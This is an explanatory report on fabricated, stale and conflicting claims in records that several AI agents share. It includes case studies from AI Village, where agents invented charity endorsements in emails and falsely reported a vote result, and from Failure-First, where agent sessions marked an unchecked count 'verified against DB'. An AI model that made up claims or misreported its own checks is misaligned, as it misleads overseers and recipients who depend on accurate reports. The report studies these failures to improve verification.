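# How organisations catch fabricated and conflicting claims when several AI systems write to one record

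## What goes wrong when several AI systems share a record

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in steps. It plans, uses a tool such as a database query, takes in the result and continues. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. When several agents read and write the same case files, database, code or stored notes, these become a shared record, which the organisation treats as its account of the facts. Each agent then works partly from what the others have entered.

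AI systems can end up sharing a record without anyone planning it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and others for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government. They found that in mid-2026 firms rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools. But agents working for different people in one firm could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

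The organisation knows the identity of each AI system and has authorised it to write to the record, but this doesn't guarantee that what it writes is true.

### An invented claim file

In this invented example, an insurer uses three AI systems to handle car repair claims. The intake system reads what customers and garages send and enters it in the claim file. The assessment system works out what the insurer should cover. The payment system reads the file and pays.

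On one claim, the intake system enters a £4,200 repair invoice that does not exist. The customer had sent photographs and a message that the car was at the garage, and the system added the document that usually comes next. The assessment system, using a quote emailed by the garage, enters a repair cost of £3,100.

The invoice is a fabricated claim, a statement presented as fact or as completed work with no source or event to support it. The term applies whether or not there was intent to deceive. The two amounts are an inconsistency, a pair of entries that cannot both be true as written.

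The insurer's access controls correctly allowed both entries. An access control checks which system is writing and whether that system may write to this part of the file. Neither check depends on whether the garage ever issued an invoice. Reid and colleagues define authorisation as making sure that each agent acts with a mandate from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The intake system has a mandate to enter invoices, so its entry was authorised under this definition.

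Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observed that most discussion of security dealt with keeping information secret, while businesses mainly needed their data to be right. *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a set of university lecture notes, lists user authentication as one concern and separation of duties between people as another, and it places consistency with the real world under the second. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of AI agents that keep information between tasks, similarly distinguish a stored item's authority (what permits it to influence an action) from its provenance (the source and steps that produced it).

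### What the file can reveal about itself

If a file lists the same payment as both £4,200 and £3,100, a simple program can detect the conflict from the file alone. It cannot determine which amount is wrong, or whether both are, but it can stop the payment and alert someone.

If the assessment system copies £4,200 from the intake system's entry instead of using the quote, the entries will match, and comparing them won't reveal the fabrication. The only way to find it is to check a primary source, meaning the database, document, instrument or event that settles the claim. Here that is the garage's ledger, or the mailbox where the invoice should have arrived. Checking a payment summary inside the file would not help if a system had filled it in from the same false entry. This mistake is called circular verification.

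A fabricated claim is more dangerous when other agents accept it, and this happens easily. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent's false output enters the shared environment, another agent treats it as real, and the rest adapt until the fabrication passes for fact. Later agents do not reliably correct the error. They cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic), in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

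Comparing the entries in a record with each other takes little work and finds conflicting claims. Finding a fabricated claim that no other entry contradicts takes more work, because someone has to check each claim against sources outside the record.

### Three ways to get the same conflict

It is easier to notice that two entries conflict than to work out why. The conflict between £4,200 and £3,100 could have arisen in at least three ways, and each needs a different fix.

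In the story so far the cause is fabrication, and the insurer should strike the false invoice out.

Suppose instead that the garage really did charge £4,200, of which £1,100 was for an old dent that the policy does not cover. The intake system recorded the whole bill under "repair cost" and the assessment system recorded only the covered part. Both entries have a source, and they conflict because the two systems interpreted the heading differently. Deleting either amount would lose good information. Reid and colleagues trace many misreadings of this kind to agents that pass each other free text, and they recommend fixed fields instead. In their example, a claims-triage agent hands over a claim number, policy number, incident date and amount instead of a paragraph. Separate fields for the full bill and the covered part would have prevented this conflict, but they would not have stopped the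 invented invoice, which also fits the field.

The third cause is timing. The garage quotes £3,100. The assessment system reads the quote and starts work. Meanwhile, the garage finds more damage and sends a genuine invoice for £4,200, which the intake system enters. The assessment system then finishes and writes £3,100, which was correct when the system read the quote.

### How correct steps produce a wrong record

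In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a real case of this kind, second by second. They ran two agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed as one system to run an organisation's services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad image, the packaged program that a service runs. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, geo, using geo's current image.

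| Time | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the services | A has three services to repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B holds the bad image as the current one |
| 6.1 s | B creates the trial copy | The copy has the bad image and is missing from A's list |
| 8.2 s | A repairs its three services | geo is good, the copy is still bad |

Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the new copy, but A judged it to be outside the incident. Nothing would have raised an alarm until the copy began to take live traffic. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the good image. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done no better, since every step was correct when the agent took it.

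Lyu and colleagues then tested ten pairs of tasks, ten times each, with every pair built to collide. Agents with no coordination reached a correct result in 13% of trials. That figure applies only to tasks that collide, and the test did not measure how often collisions happen in ordinary work.

Databases have long had the problem of writes based on outdated reads, but language models make it worse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model may think for seconds or minutes, while the action that follows takes milliseconds. Other systems can change the record several times in between. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides the work into read, generation and write phases, and locates the danger in the long generation phase. In his constructed example, a booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June, the user moves the trip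 to 21 June while the agent is drafting, and the agent books the 14th.

One variant is what Yang and colleagues call a lost update. Two agents read the same version of a file, each changes a different part, and each writes the whole file back. The later write silently erases the earlier agent's work. A search for inconsistent entries would miss this because the conflicting entry is gone. Khan reproduced a fault of this type in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test.

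The theory is recent. In March 2026 *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) could still report that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. Khan gave formal definitions of four such faults in June. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, supply a compact definition for the simplest one. Let *o* be what an agent saw when it read a resource *R*. At a later step *j*, the observation is stale if

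*o* is still in the agent's context, and *o* ≠ read<sub>*j*</sub>(*R*),

where read<sub>*j*</sub>(*R*) is what the agent would get by reading *R* again at step *j*.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 40 question-answering tasks. They altered a fact in the source files, waited until the model had read it, and immediately restored the original. With no help, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. A notice that the file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. When the software repaired the outdated text in the model's context, all three models answered all 40 correctly. Every task contained a forced change, so these results are also for the bad case. Still, the notice's weak effect seems important, since a warning is the easiest remedy for an organisation to try.

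Databases have two standard ways to prevent conflicting changes, but Lyu and colleagues found that both work poorly for AI agents. The first, locking, keeps other agents away from an item until one has finished with it. In their trials, locking was barely faster than running the agents one at a time, and it caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, in which agents were stuck waiting for each other. The second lets agents work freely, checks at the end whether anything an agent read has changed, and discards that agent's work if so. This was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as much model text. The researchers' design instead notifies the affected agent of the change and lets it fix the part of its work that depended on the old information. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. It failed in five of a hundred trials, each time because the agent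 received the notice but misjudged whether the change mattered.

### Where a claim can be stopped

An organisation can stop a bad claim before it enters the record, before another system reads it, or before anyone acts on it. These three stages roughly follow Ding and colleagues' account of the life of a stored item, from writing and validation through retrieval to action.

The check at the first point is a write gate, which a claim must pass to enter the record. The insurer's gate might refuse any invoice that arrives without the original document. Nothing has yet built on the claim, so it is easy to reject. A gate cannot catch a value that is true on entry and later goes out of date, but a check at reading can if the change comes before the read. If the value changes after the read, the agent's context already holds the outdated copy, which Liu and colleagues' software repairs before the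 agent uses it again. In the claim file, a check at reading could also hide an unconfirmed invoice from the payment system while a clerk rings the garage.

The last chance to catch the false invoice is just before payment. Lyu and colleagues treat payments and outgoing mail as a special case, because no later step can undo them, and hold them back until every agent earlier in the agreed order has finished. By then, an assessment, a letter to the customer and a reserve in the accounts may already rely on the false invoice, and blocking the payment does not correct them.

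### Two kinds of error in a check

A checker is the program, AI system or person that decides whether a claim has support. Checkers sometimes accept fabricated claims (false acceptances) and sometimes reject sound ones (false rejections).

Suppose the insurer's systems enter 1,000 statements, 50 of which are fabricated. The check catches 40 of the fabricated statements but also rejects 38 sound ones.

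| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sound | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The check misses 10 of 50 fabrications, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and rejects 38 of 950 sound claims, a false rejection rate of 4%. About 1.1% of the accepted claims are fabricated, compared with 5% of all claims before the check. However, 38 of the 78 rejections, or 49%, are wrong, so a clerk who reviews them may start approving rejected claims without examining them properly.

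Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the check gets 952 of the 1,000 decisions right and accepting everything would get 950 right.

The share of wrong rejections also depends heavily on how common fabrication is. If *p* is the fabricated share of all claims, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

share of rejections that are wrong = *r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*].

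When *p* is 5%, this gives the 49% above. If only 5 claims in 1,000 were fabricated and the check performed as before, it would catch 4 of them and reject about 40 sound claims. Roughly ten in eleven rejections would then be mistaken. So as an organisation's systems fabricate fewer claims, a larger share of the rejections will be mistaken even if the check performs the same.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured both errors for the timing problem. They scripted operations such as deleting a file or revoking a user's role, and had a second writer change the data just before each operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new audit entry, were harmless. In the 1,600 harmless cases, the first guard rejected every operation because it blocked on any change in the system. A second guard, which checked only for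 a new version number on the item in question, rejected 80%. A third tested the conditions for safety, such as whether a needed approval still stood, and rejected none. Under the conditions of the main test, none of the three guards let an unsafe write through.

The version guard failed when it relied on information from the models it was checking. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small language models, and in one arm the guard took the expected version number from the model's proposal instead of from the software's log of what the model had been shown. Unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions in that arm. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a number other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and when the wrong number happened to match the changed item's version, the guard let the write pass. Zheng and colleagues also tested the guard that checks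 safety conditions against five hazards that its written conditions did not cover, and all five got past it.

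## AI Village: how agents from several companies spread false claims

In the hypothetical insurance file, one system adds an invoice that never existed, and a second system could copy it. Agents have both made up claims and copied them in AI Village, a public project of the non-profit Sage. There, agents built on competing companies' models work side by side on open-ended, real-world goals, and anyone can watch.

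*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) gives the organisers' account of the project. Between April and December 2025, the organisers gave a changing group of agents 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and selling merchandise. In total, the group included 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and Google account. The agents shared a group chat and worked on common documents.

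Each agent keeps its own file of notes, which the software includes in every prompt (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*, 2026). After about 40 actions, the agent adds whatever it chooses to keep and starts a new session. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. A false claim can therefore pass from one agent's chat message into another agent's notes, and from there into an email or document long after the original message is no longer visible.

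### The Heifer International emails

In late 2025 the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1, an agent built on one of Anthropic's models, made a web tool that screened people for benefits eligibility, and the other Claude agents helped promote it by emailing charities. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) reports that only one charity, Heifer International, answered. It turned the tool down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

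The trouble began when Sonnet 4.5 misread Heifer's polite refusal as evidence that Heifer had reviewed the tool. According to Tekofsky, the reply said only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Kozobarich, an outside observer, calls the refusal "likely automated" in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). If so, perhaps nobody at Heifer had looked at the tool.

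Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The agent called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of a product. According to Kozobarich, the supposed validation went into memory as something to include in all future outreach.

The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and once that a senior director there had tested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it, and added one or two more charities that it said were about to start using it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential in addiction recovery programmes. Kozobarich quotes a claim that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%. Opus 4.1 eventually told people that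 Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

One of the false claims credited a real test to the wrong party. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3, an OpenAI agent in the Village, had run that test. Checking only whether the test took place would not have caught the error.

Opus 4.1 was well placed to stop the false claim from spreading, because Heifer had sent it a refusal. Tekofsky found both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's "social proof" claim in Opus 4.1's notes, with nothing else on the subject. The notes are part of every prompt, so Opus 4.1's prompt contained both statements whenever it wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in its reasoning and suggests that "doublethink" is the most obvious explanation.

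A search for inconsistencies in those notes would probably not have helped much. A charity can turn down a tool and still think well of it, so "declined" and "validated" do not strictly contradict each other. "Declined" does contradict "deploying globally", but by the time that phrase appeared, the claim was in outgoing emails. To catch the claim early, someone would have had to ask which words in Heifer's reply supported "validated".

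The agents would probably have invented some endorsements even without Sonnet 4.5's first message, though the retelling gave them a real charity's name to build on. Their other batch of emails promoted a daily word puzzle to games journalists and podcast hosts, and no agent had supplied a false claim to start from. Most of the Claude agents began accurately but drifted into making false claims after five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were using it, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and usage figures.

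Across both batches, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and most contained factual errors. They also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. GPT-5 sent seven emails and showed the same pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. Seven emails from each is too few to rank the companies' models, especially since the Claude agents got worse the more they wrote.

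### The vote that another agent checked

A few months earlier, o3 had made a false claim that did not last. It was leading the agents in organising a public event. Viewers, who could still write in the group chat, urged the agents to hold an election. Sonnet 3.7 voted for o3 to stay as leader, and Claude Opus 4 voted against. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained by accident because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay by default.

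Viewers then encouraged a public vote and asked for the result. Without checking, o3 reported a result in its own favour. Sonnet 3.7 opened the vote count and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the position.

The vote count was a primary source that another agent could open, and the number settled the question. It was just as important that people had asked for the result, because that gave agents a reason to look. Sonnet 3.7 then read the votes themselves rather than o3's report of them.

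In the Heifer case, the primary sources were two emails, each sent to a different agent. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 apparently had only Sonnet 4.5's description to rely on. Opus 4.1 had received a refusal itself, but nothing required it to reread that refusal before citing Heifer's approval. The organisers had closed the chat to viewers by then, so no outsider could ask for evidence there. The charities that received the agents' emails could have asked Heifer, but they had little reason to.

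The organisers later told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. By June 2026, agents needed a person to approve the recipient and content of most outreach. This works like a write gate on outgoing messages, but with a different test. Binksmith says the organisers approve a message if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. The stated test does not require reviewers to look for invented endorsements, though they might well notice one.

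### Placeholders that became facts

o3 also had a habit of filling gaps with made-up data. When the organisers gave it an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed an invented name and password as placeholders. Asked for a personal website, it made up a whole person, Alex Doe. Another time it failed to find the data it wanted and created what it called "synthetic" data instead.

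A placeholder is harmless as long as everyone knows it is one. Tekofsky hypothesised that as o3 shortened its notes, it kept the invented value but dropped the warning. The organisers concluded that o3 invented data and then forgot it was fake far more than the other agents did, though Tekofsky gives no counts. Kozobarich describes a similar process in the Village generally. Within a session, an agent can check its action log when something looks wrong, but after several rounds of summary only the conclusion is left, and the agent takes it as given. With no record of where it came from, an invented value looks the same as one from a real source.

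The o3 invention that wasted the most time was a list of 93 contacts for the public event. The list did not exist, but every agent came to treat it as real, and the Village lost more than eight hours. Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025) lists other things o3 made up, including a phone, a budget and merchandise sales.

While working on the same goal, Sonnet 3.7 caught the invented vote count but accepted the invented contact list, although asking to see the list would have been about as easy as opening the count. This suggests that the difference depended less on the model's ability than on whether anyone had prompted a check.

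In a later goal, the agents had to complete as many benchmark tasks as they could. o3 put itself in charge of the master tracking document and logged everyone's progress instead of doing the tasks. Tekofsky does not report false entries in the tracker, but the arrangement was poor because the agent most prone to inventing data was keeping the shared record, and some of the reports it relied on were unreliable. Opus 4, for example, claimed to have completed over 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. The organisers eventually removed o3 from the Village after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

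These falsehoods are hard to find by looking for an intention to deceive. In November 2025, Tekofsky knew of no case in which a Village agent had stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then lied. The organisers later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so, such as by reporting fake URLs or actions it never took. When Sonnet 3.7 made up usage figures for the word puzzle, it wrote in its visible reasoning only that such figures would demonstrate relevance.

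### How far the evidence goes

Most of these accounts come from the people who run AI Village, and the rest from dedicated viewers. Tekofsky calls the events "existence proofs". They show that agents can behave this way, but not how often they do.

The Village ran one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so nobody can separate a model's habits from the effects of its history. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its notes and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a system fault, which a fresh copy might not have done. The agents also had to operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, which the early 2025 models did badly. An organisation would normally give them narrower jobs. Observers write up the striking episodes, and no one has counted the sound claims that agents passed on. To measure how readily a falsehood spreads, researchers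 have to plant one in a shared memory under controlled conditions and count the agents that take it up.

### Newer models in 2026

The o3 and Heifer episodes involved models from 2025. Tekofsky's February 2026 review was hopeful about their successors, describing the agents of late 2025 as more truthful than those of the spring. GPT-5.2 had not invented resources as o3 had. Later reports are less encouraging about what happens once a false claim starts to spread.

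*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro reported its own mistakes as software bugs. It once led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. The Claude agents gradually accepted that the environment was broken and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. The project's director told the agents that the problems were mainly user error. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, but they could not be reproduced. It then recorded the correct conclusion in its notes, but falsely credited itself with disproving the bugs and left out the director.

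In March 2026 the agents built a video game together while randomly chosen saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into it. The others could vote out anyone they suspected. DeepSeek-V3.2 announced that it had found "EGG" spelled in the blank spaces of a script by GPT-5, but it had assigned letters to some untidy indentation. The vote against GPT-5 was unanimous, though it was never a saboteur (Tekofsky, *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, 2026).

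Kozobarich describes another dispute in the same game, which good evidence did not settle. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped log, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat, and some agents could not find the message. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. Unlike o3, which had backed down when Sonnet 3.7 read the vote count, Sonnet 4.5 kept to its denial, and no agent had the job of ruling on the evidence.

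Gemini 3.1 Pro, which joined in March 2026, distorted a claim on its own. It had made a note to avoid some discussion threads because the agents there were talking in circles. When it compressed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) identifies the change by comparing the two versions.

A case from August 2026 is closer to the Heifer one, because it also began with a misreading that other agents confirmed. Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on Manifold Markets, a prediction site, and users there were pressing it to repay. On 6 August, Claude Opus 4.5 messaged one of those users, passing on a request that Opus 4.6 send all its money to the lender. The next day Opus 4.5 found the message in its own account, did not remember sending it and concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2, which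 was responsible for the other agents' wellbeing during that goal, had already been classing such messages as a coordinated pressure campaign, and it accepted the impersonation claim as further proof. Three of the agents then presented the impersonation as fact in a draft article. A viewer, floomf2653, later checked the recordings and found that Opus 4.5 had sent the message itself (*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, 2026).

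Gemini 2.5 Pro had been convinced for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. In June 2026 the organisers asked the other agents to help it through the chat, and let them take over its computer on request, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro ran basic network tests that disproved the idea and withdrew the claim the same afternoon, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). The tests probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much, because every agent in the Village was also trying to change its mind.

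Several of the agents at fault in 2026 were 2025 models that the organisers had kept running, but GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were newer. Some newer agents resist false claims. In *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026), the organisers describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along with a fictional performance metric that DeepSeek-V3.2 was pushing on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers rate DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent that most often dupes others, and they still find it hard to predict when an agent will push back. They have opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers, and Binksmith lists questions that someone could now answer, including which agents over-report success the most.

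## A metrics file marked verified that nobody had checked

In AI Village, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped a false claim by opening the vote count instead of trusting o3's report of it. At Failure-First, a small AI safety research project, a series of agents passed on a wrong figure and marked it as verified without querying the database that would have corrected it.

Adrian Wedd is the only human member of Failure-First, which describes the rest of its team as sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with a standing role such as data curation or policy. The project sends AI models prompts meant to make them misbehave and stores each response as a test result. A language model then grades how the tested model behaved.

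The agents rely on two shared files to carry information between sessions. AGENT_STATE.md holds coordination notes, which each agent reads when it starts and updates when it finishes. CANONICAL_METRICS.md holds the project's official counts. The results are in a database, which is the primary source for any count.

Failure-First reported in March 2026 that its human operator had checked the metrics file against the live database. The file's figures, marked verified, were 17,311 graded results and 220 ungraded ones. The database held 10,944 graded results and 6,342 ungraded ones.

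### How the number became "verified"

Failure-First traced the number through the version history of the two files. An agent queried the database and entered a graded count. Agents in later sessions carried the number forward, with notes that they had corrected it to the true count or that it was "verified against DB". At least one of them had only read the number in the metrics file and confirmed that AGENT_STATE.md gave the same one. That check was circular because an earlier agent had filled in one file from the other.

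The metrics file also had a "Last verified" date at the top, which each agent updated. This made the number look freshly verified after every session, although nobody had checked it against the database.

Both the number and the statement that someone had checked it were fabricated. The statement probably did more to make the error persist, since an agent that reads "verified against DB" has little reason to check the number.

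Some simple probability shows why comparing the files was useless. When a check finds a match, the odds that the number is right change as follows:

odds after the check = odds before × P(match | number right) / P(match | number wrong).

If both files got the number from the same entry, they will almost certainly match whether it is right or wrong, so a match doesn't change the odds that it is right. Comparing the two copies can reveal a copying error, but not an error in the original entry. The version history shows where the numbers came from, so no formal test of independence is needed here. Suppose instead that an agent queries the database, and that a wrong number would match the result only 1% of the time. A match would then raise odds of 4 to 1 to about 400 to 1.

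The same thing can happen when agents compare opinions instead of files. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) warns that agents with the same biases make correlated errors that look like strong agreement. Failure-First's agents were all Claude Code sessions working from the same notes.

Failure-First attributes the shortcut to efficiency. Querying the database seems redundant when the answer is already in a file, and the project's standing instructions for agents included "If a deterministic path exists, do not explore." This explanation is plausible, but the project did not test it. A database query is also a deterministic path, so the instruction doesn't clearly favour reading the file.

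### An error that the total would have hidden

| | Metrics file | Database | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 17,311 | 10,944 | +6,367 (+58.2%) |
| Ungraded | 220 | 6,342 | −6,122 (−96.5%) |
| Total | 17,531 | 17,286 | +245 (+1.4%) |

The two errors almost cancel. A check that compared the file's total with the number of results in the database, and allowed a difference of 2%, would have passed the file. Some tolerance would be reasonable for a database that keeps receiving new results. But the file's figures put the share of results graded at 98.7%, when the project had graded 63.3% and had a backlog of more than 6,000.

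The false graded count is also only 25 away from the true total of 17,286. An agent may have entered an earlier count of all results under the heading for graded ones. Failure-First does not suggest this explanation, and it would not account for the 220. If the explanation is right, the error began with a real number under the wrong heading, like the full garage bill under "repair cost" in the insurance example.

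The project never confirmed which session the number came from, so it is unclear whether the agent ran the wrong query, misreported the answer or made the number up.

### What each remedy would have caught

Failure-First proposes five safeguards. The most direct is a compulsory source query, under which agents may call a number verified only if they got it from the database. This would have exposed the error at the first update after the false entry, as long as the query counted the right thing. If the first agent had counted all results by mistake, a second agent that reused its query would have got the same wrong answer. The project therefore also proposes a fixed script that compares the database with the metrics file. Agents would have to run it before changing the date, and a person could review it once and then rely on it.

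Another project was already using one in February 2026. For the *Numbers Registry Verification Report* (2026), a script recounted a study's recorded figures from the source files. It confirmed a count of 2,106 records and flagged a claimed split of 41% to 59% that was really 38.5% to 61.5%. It also passed a figure of 702 with the note "expected 234", so someone still has to read the output.

It matters whether software enforces the query or agents are merely told to run it. Failure-First wants agents' notes to distinguish "I queried the database and got X" from "CANONICAL_METRICS.md says X", which is sensible but depends on the agents complying. Takase's *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) has some evidence from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen AI roles from shared documents. The business had written rules telling agents to search for existing work before starting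 new research, but it still found 19 cases in which the team had worked out something it already knew. The human caught 14 of them, automatic checks caught five, and the written rules caught none.

The zero is weaker evidence against the rules than it seems. Takase later pointed out that it had found the 19 cases by searching for the human's corrections, so it would have missed any case where a rule worked. In a separate test, the business replayed past failures with and without the relevant rule in the model's context. The rule cut the strongest model's failure rate from 9% to 3%, though the numbers were small. Rules seem to help somewhat, but an automatic check can also block the write and leave a log entry. Takase's checks raised many false alarms, and only about one in eight alarms from the checks on writing was genuine. A script that compares two counts should do better, because it doesn't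 have to judge whether two pieces of research are similar.

The second safeguard uses hashes, which are short strings that a program computes from data and that change if the data change. Under Failure-First's proposal, the query tool would return a hash of its result, and each entry would also carry a hash of the query, the time and the agent's identity. An agent that had only compared the two files would have had no new hash to enter, so its new "Last verified" date would have stood out.

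This works only if the software writes the hash, because an agent could copy an old one or compute one from the false number. Failure-First also suggests that if two verified entries have the same query hash, the second check was redundant. That would unfairly flag two agents that each ran the standard query, since the same query always gives the same hash. The database's log of when each query ran would be better evidence.

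Hashes also don't show whether a description is accurate. Wikileague's *Pass C deep metadata review* (2026) found that all 127 files with a recorded hash in its document archive were unchanged. The archive's descriptions still varied in accuracy, and an earlier audit had found documents with a "status promoted without substantive content".

The third safeguard is expiry. A number would lose its verified status after a set time or number of sessions, and an agent would have to check it again. Expiry based on the "Last verified" date would have caught nothing, because the agents kept renewing that date. Failure-First's *Verification Hallucination in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a policy brief on the same case, has auditors go by the age of the underlying query instead. The false count would have expired a fixed time after the first query, however often agents edited the file. Expiry limits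 how long an error can last, and it also catches numbers that have gone out of date.

A more drastic option is to stop storing the number. Takase's *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) describes a role that loaded its own notes at the start of every session. An outdated line in those notes led it to give three confident wrong answers, each corrected only by going to the original source. The business emptied the notes file and had the role look up current information when needed. Failure-First could likewise produce its counts from the database on request, but it would have to watch for other copies. After Takase emptied one role's notes, it found that the role's status file had grown into a 66 KB journal that also loaded at every start.

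Under the fourth safeguard, a second agent would re-check a random sample of the numbers the first agent had marked verified. If each session re-checks a share *f* of the numbers, a false one has a (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup> chance of going undetected for *m* sessions. With 10% re-checked per session, that chance is 35% after ten sessions and about 10% after 22. The second agent has to query the database, because if it only compares the two files, it will approve the false number again. The policy brief recommends checking a larger share where errors would do more harm. Sampling makes sense for a record with thousands of entries that are slow to check, but for a file with a few counts, recomputing them all would be simpler.

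Failure-First credits the last safeguard, a human check before a number goes into an outside document, with finding the error. The operator found it by querying the database. Someone who read only the metrics file would have seen two plausible numbers and a recent date. The case therefore supports querying the source at least as much as human review, and a script could have made the same comparison earlier. Failure-First does not say what prompted the operator to look, or how long the false count had gone uncorrected.

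Leaving the check until publication is also risky, because by then a number may have become part of an argument. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted false figures at the first stage of a chain of agents. The figures turned into calculations, then prose, then approved conclusions, and became harder to detect at each step. The false count at Failure-First was still a bare number that anyone could look up. A sentence such as "the project has graded nearly all its results" would have been harder to trace to a query.

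### One project's account of itself

All of this comes from one project's report on its own error. The policy brief, which is marked as a draft, calls the findings "directionally indicative". Failure-First sells safety audits, advice on complying with the EU's AI Act and assessment packages for up to 50,000 Australian dollars, so it benefits if readers find the problem alarming. But a firm that sells evaluations has little to gain from inventing an embarrassing error in its own evaluation data. According to the project's team page, agent sessions produce its reports and Wedd reviews them, so an agent probably wrote this account of agents falsely claiming to have checked things.

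One case cannot establish the report's claim that the failure is a structural property of multi-agent systems. The report also compares the case to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, without citing any sources. The policy brief leaves Enron out. The cases are similar in that a reviewer who accepts an earlier approval adds confidence without adding evidence. But Enron's managers set out to deceive, and issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities, whereas Failure-First stresses that none of its agents intended to deceive anyone.

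An independent case suggests that false verification is not unique to this project. *Verification Theater in AI Agent Work* (Serrag, 2026) describes an auditor agent that invented evidence of its checks three times. Once it reported confirming a web page in a browser when every browser call had failed. An automatic gate, a repeated measurement and a person who opened the page exposed the false reports. Serrag had already paired models from different companies, but this did not prevent the false reports. The fault differs from the one at Failure-First because a single agent made up the evidence rather than inheriting it, but in both cases the correction came from outside the agents' own reports.

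Nobody seems to have measured how common circular verification is. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) cites data from seven multi-agent frameworks in which 23.5% of observed failures involved verification, but that category also includes agents that stopped too early or checked only part of the work.

Failure-First corrected the metrics file, but it may not have checked some of its later figures either. One later count lists 134,321 results, of which language models had graded 54,164, or 40.3%. Failure-First's *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (2026) describes 135,305 results, less than 1% more than that total, as graded by language models. The project may have graded about 80,000 more results between the two counts, or someone may have presented the total as the graded count. Failure-First's *How AI systems fail* also gives the number of models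 as 190 in one place and 258 in another.

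## Giving one system the sources and the power to reject

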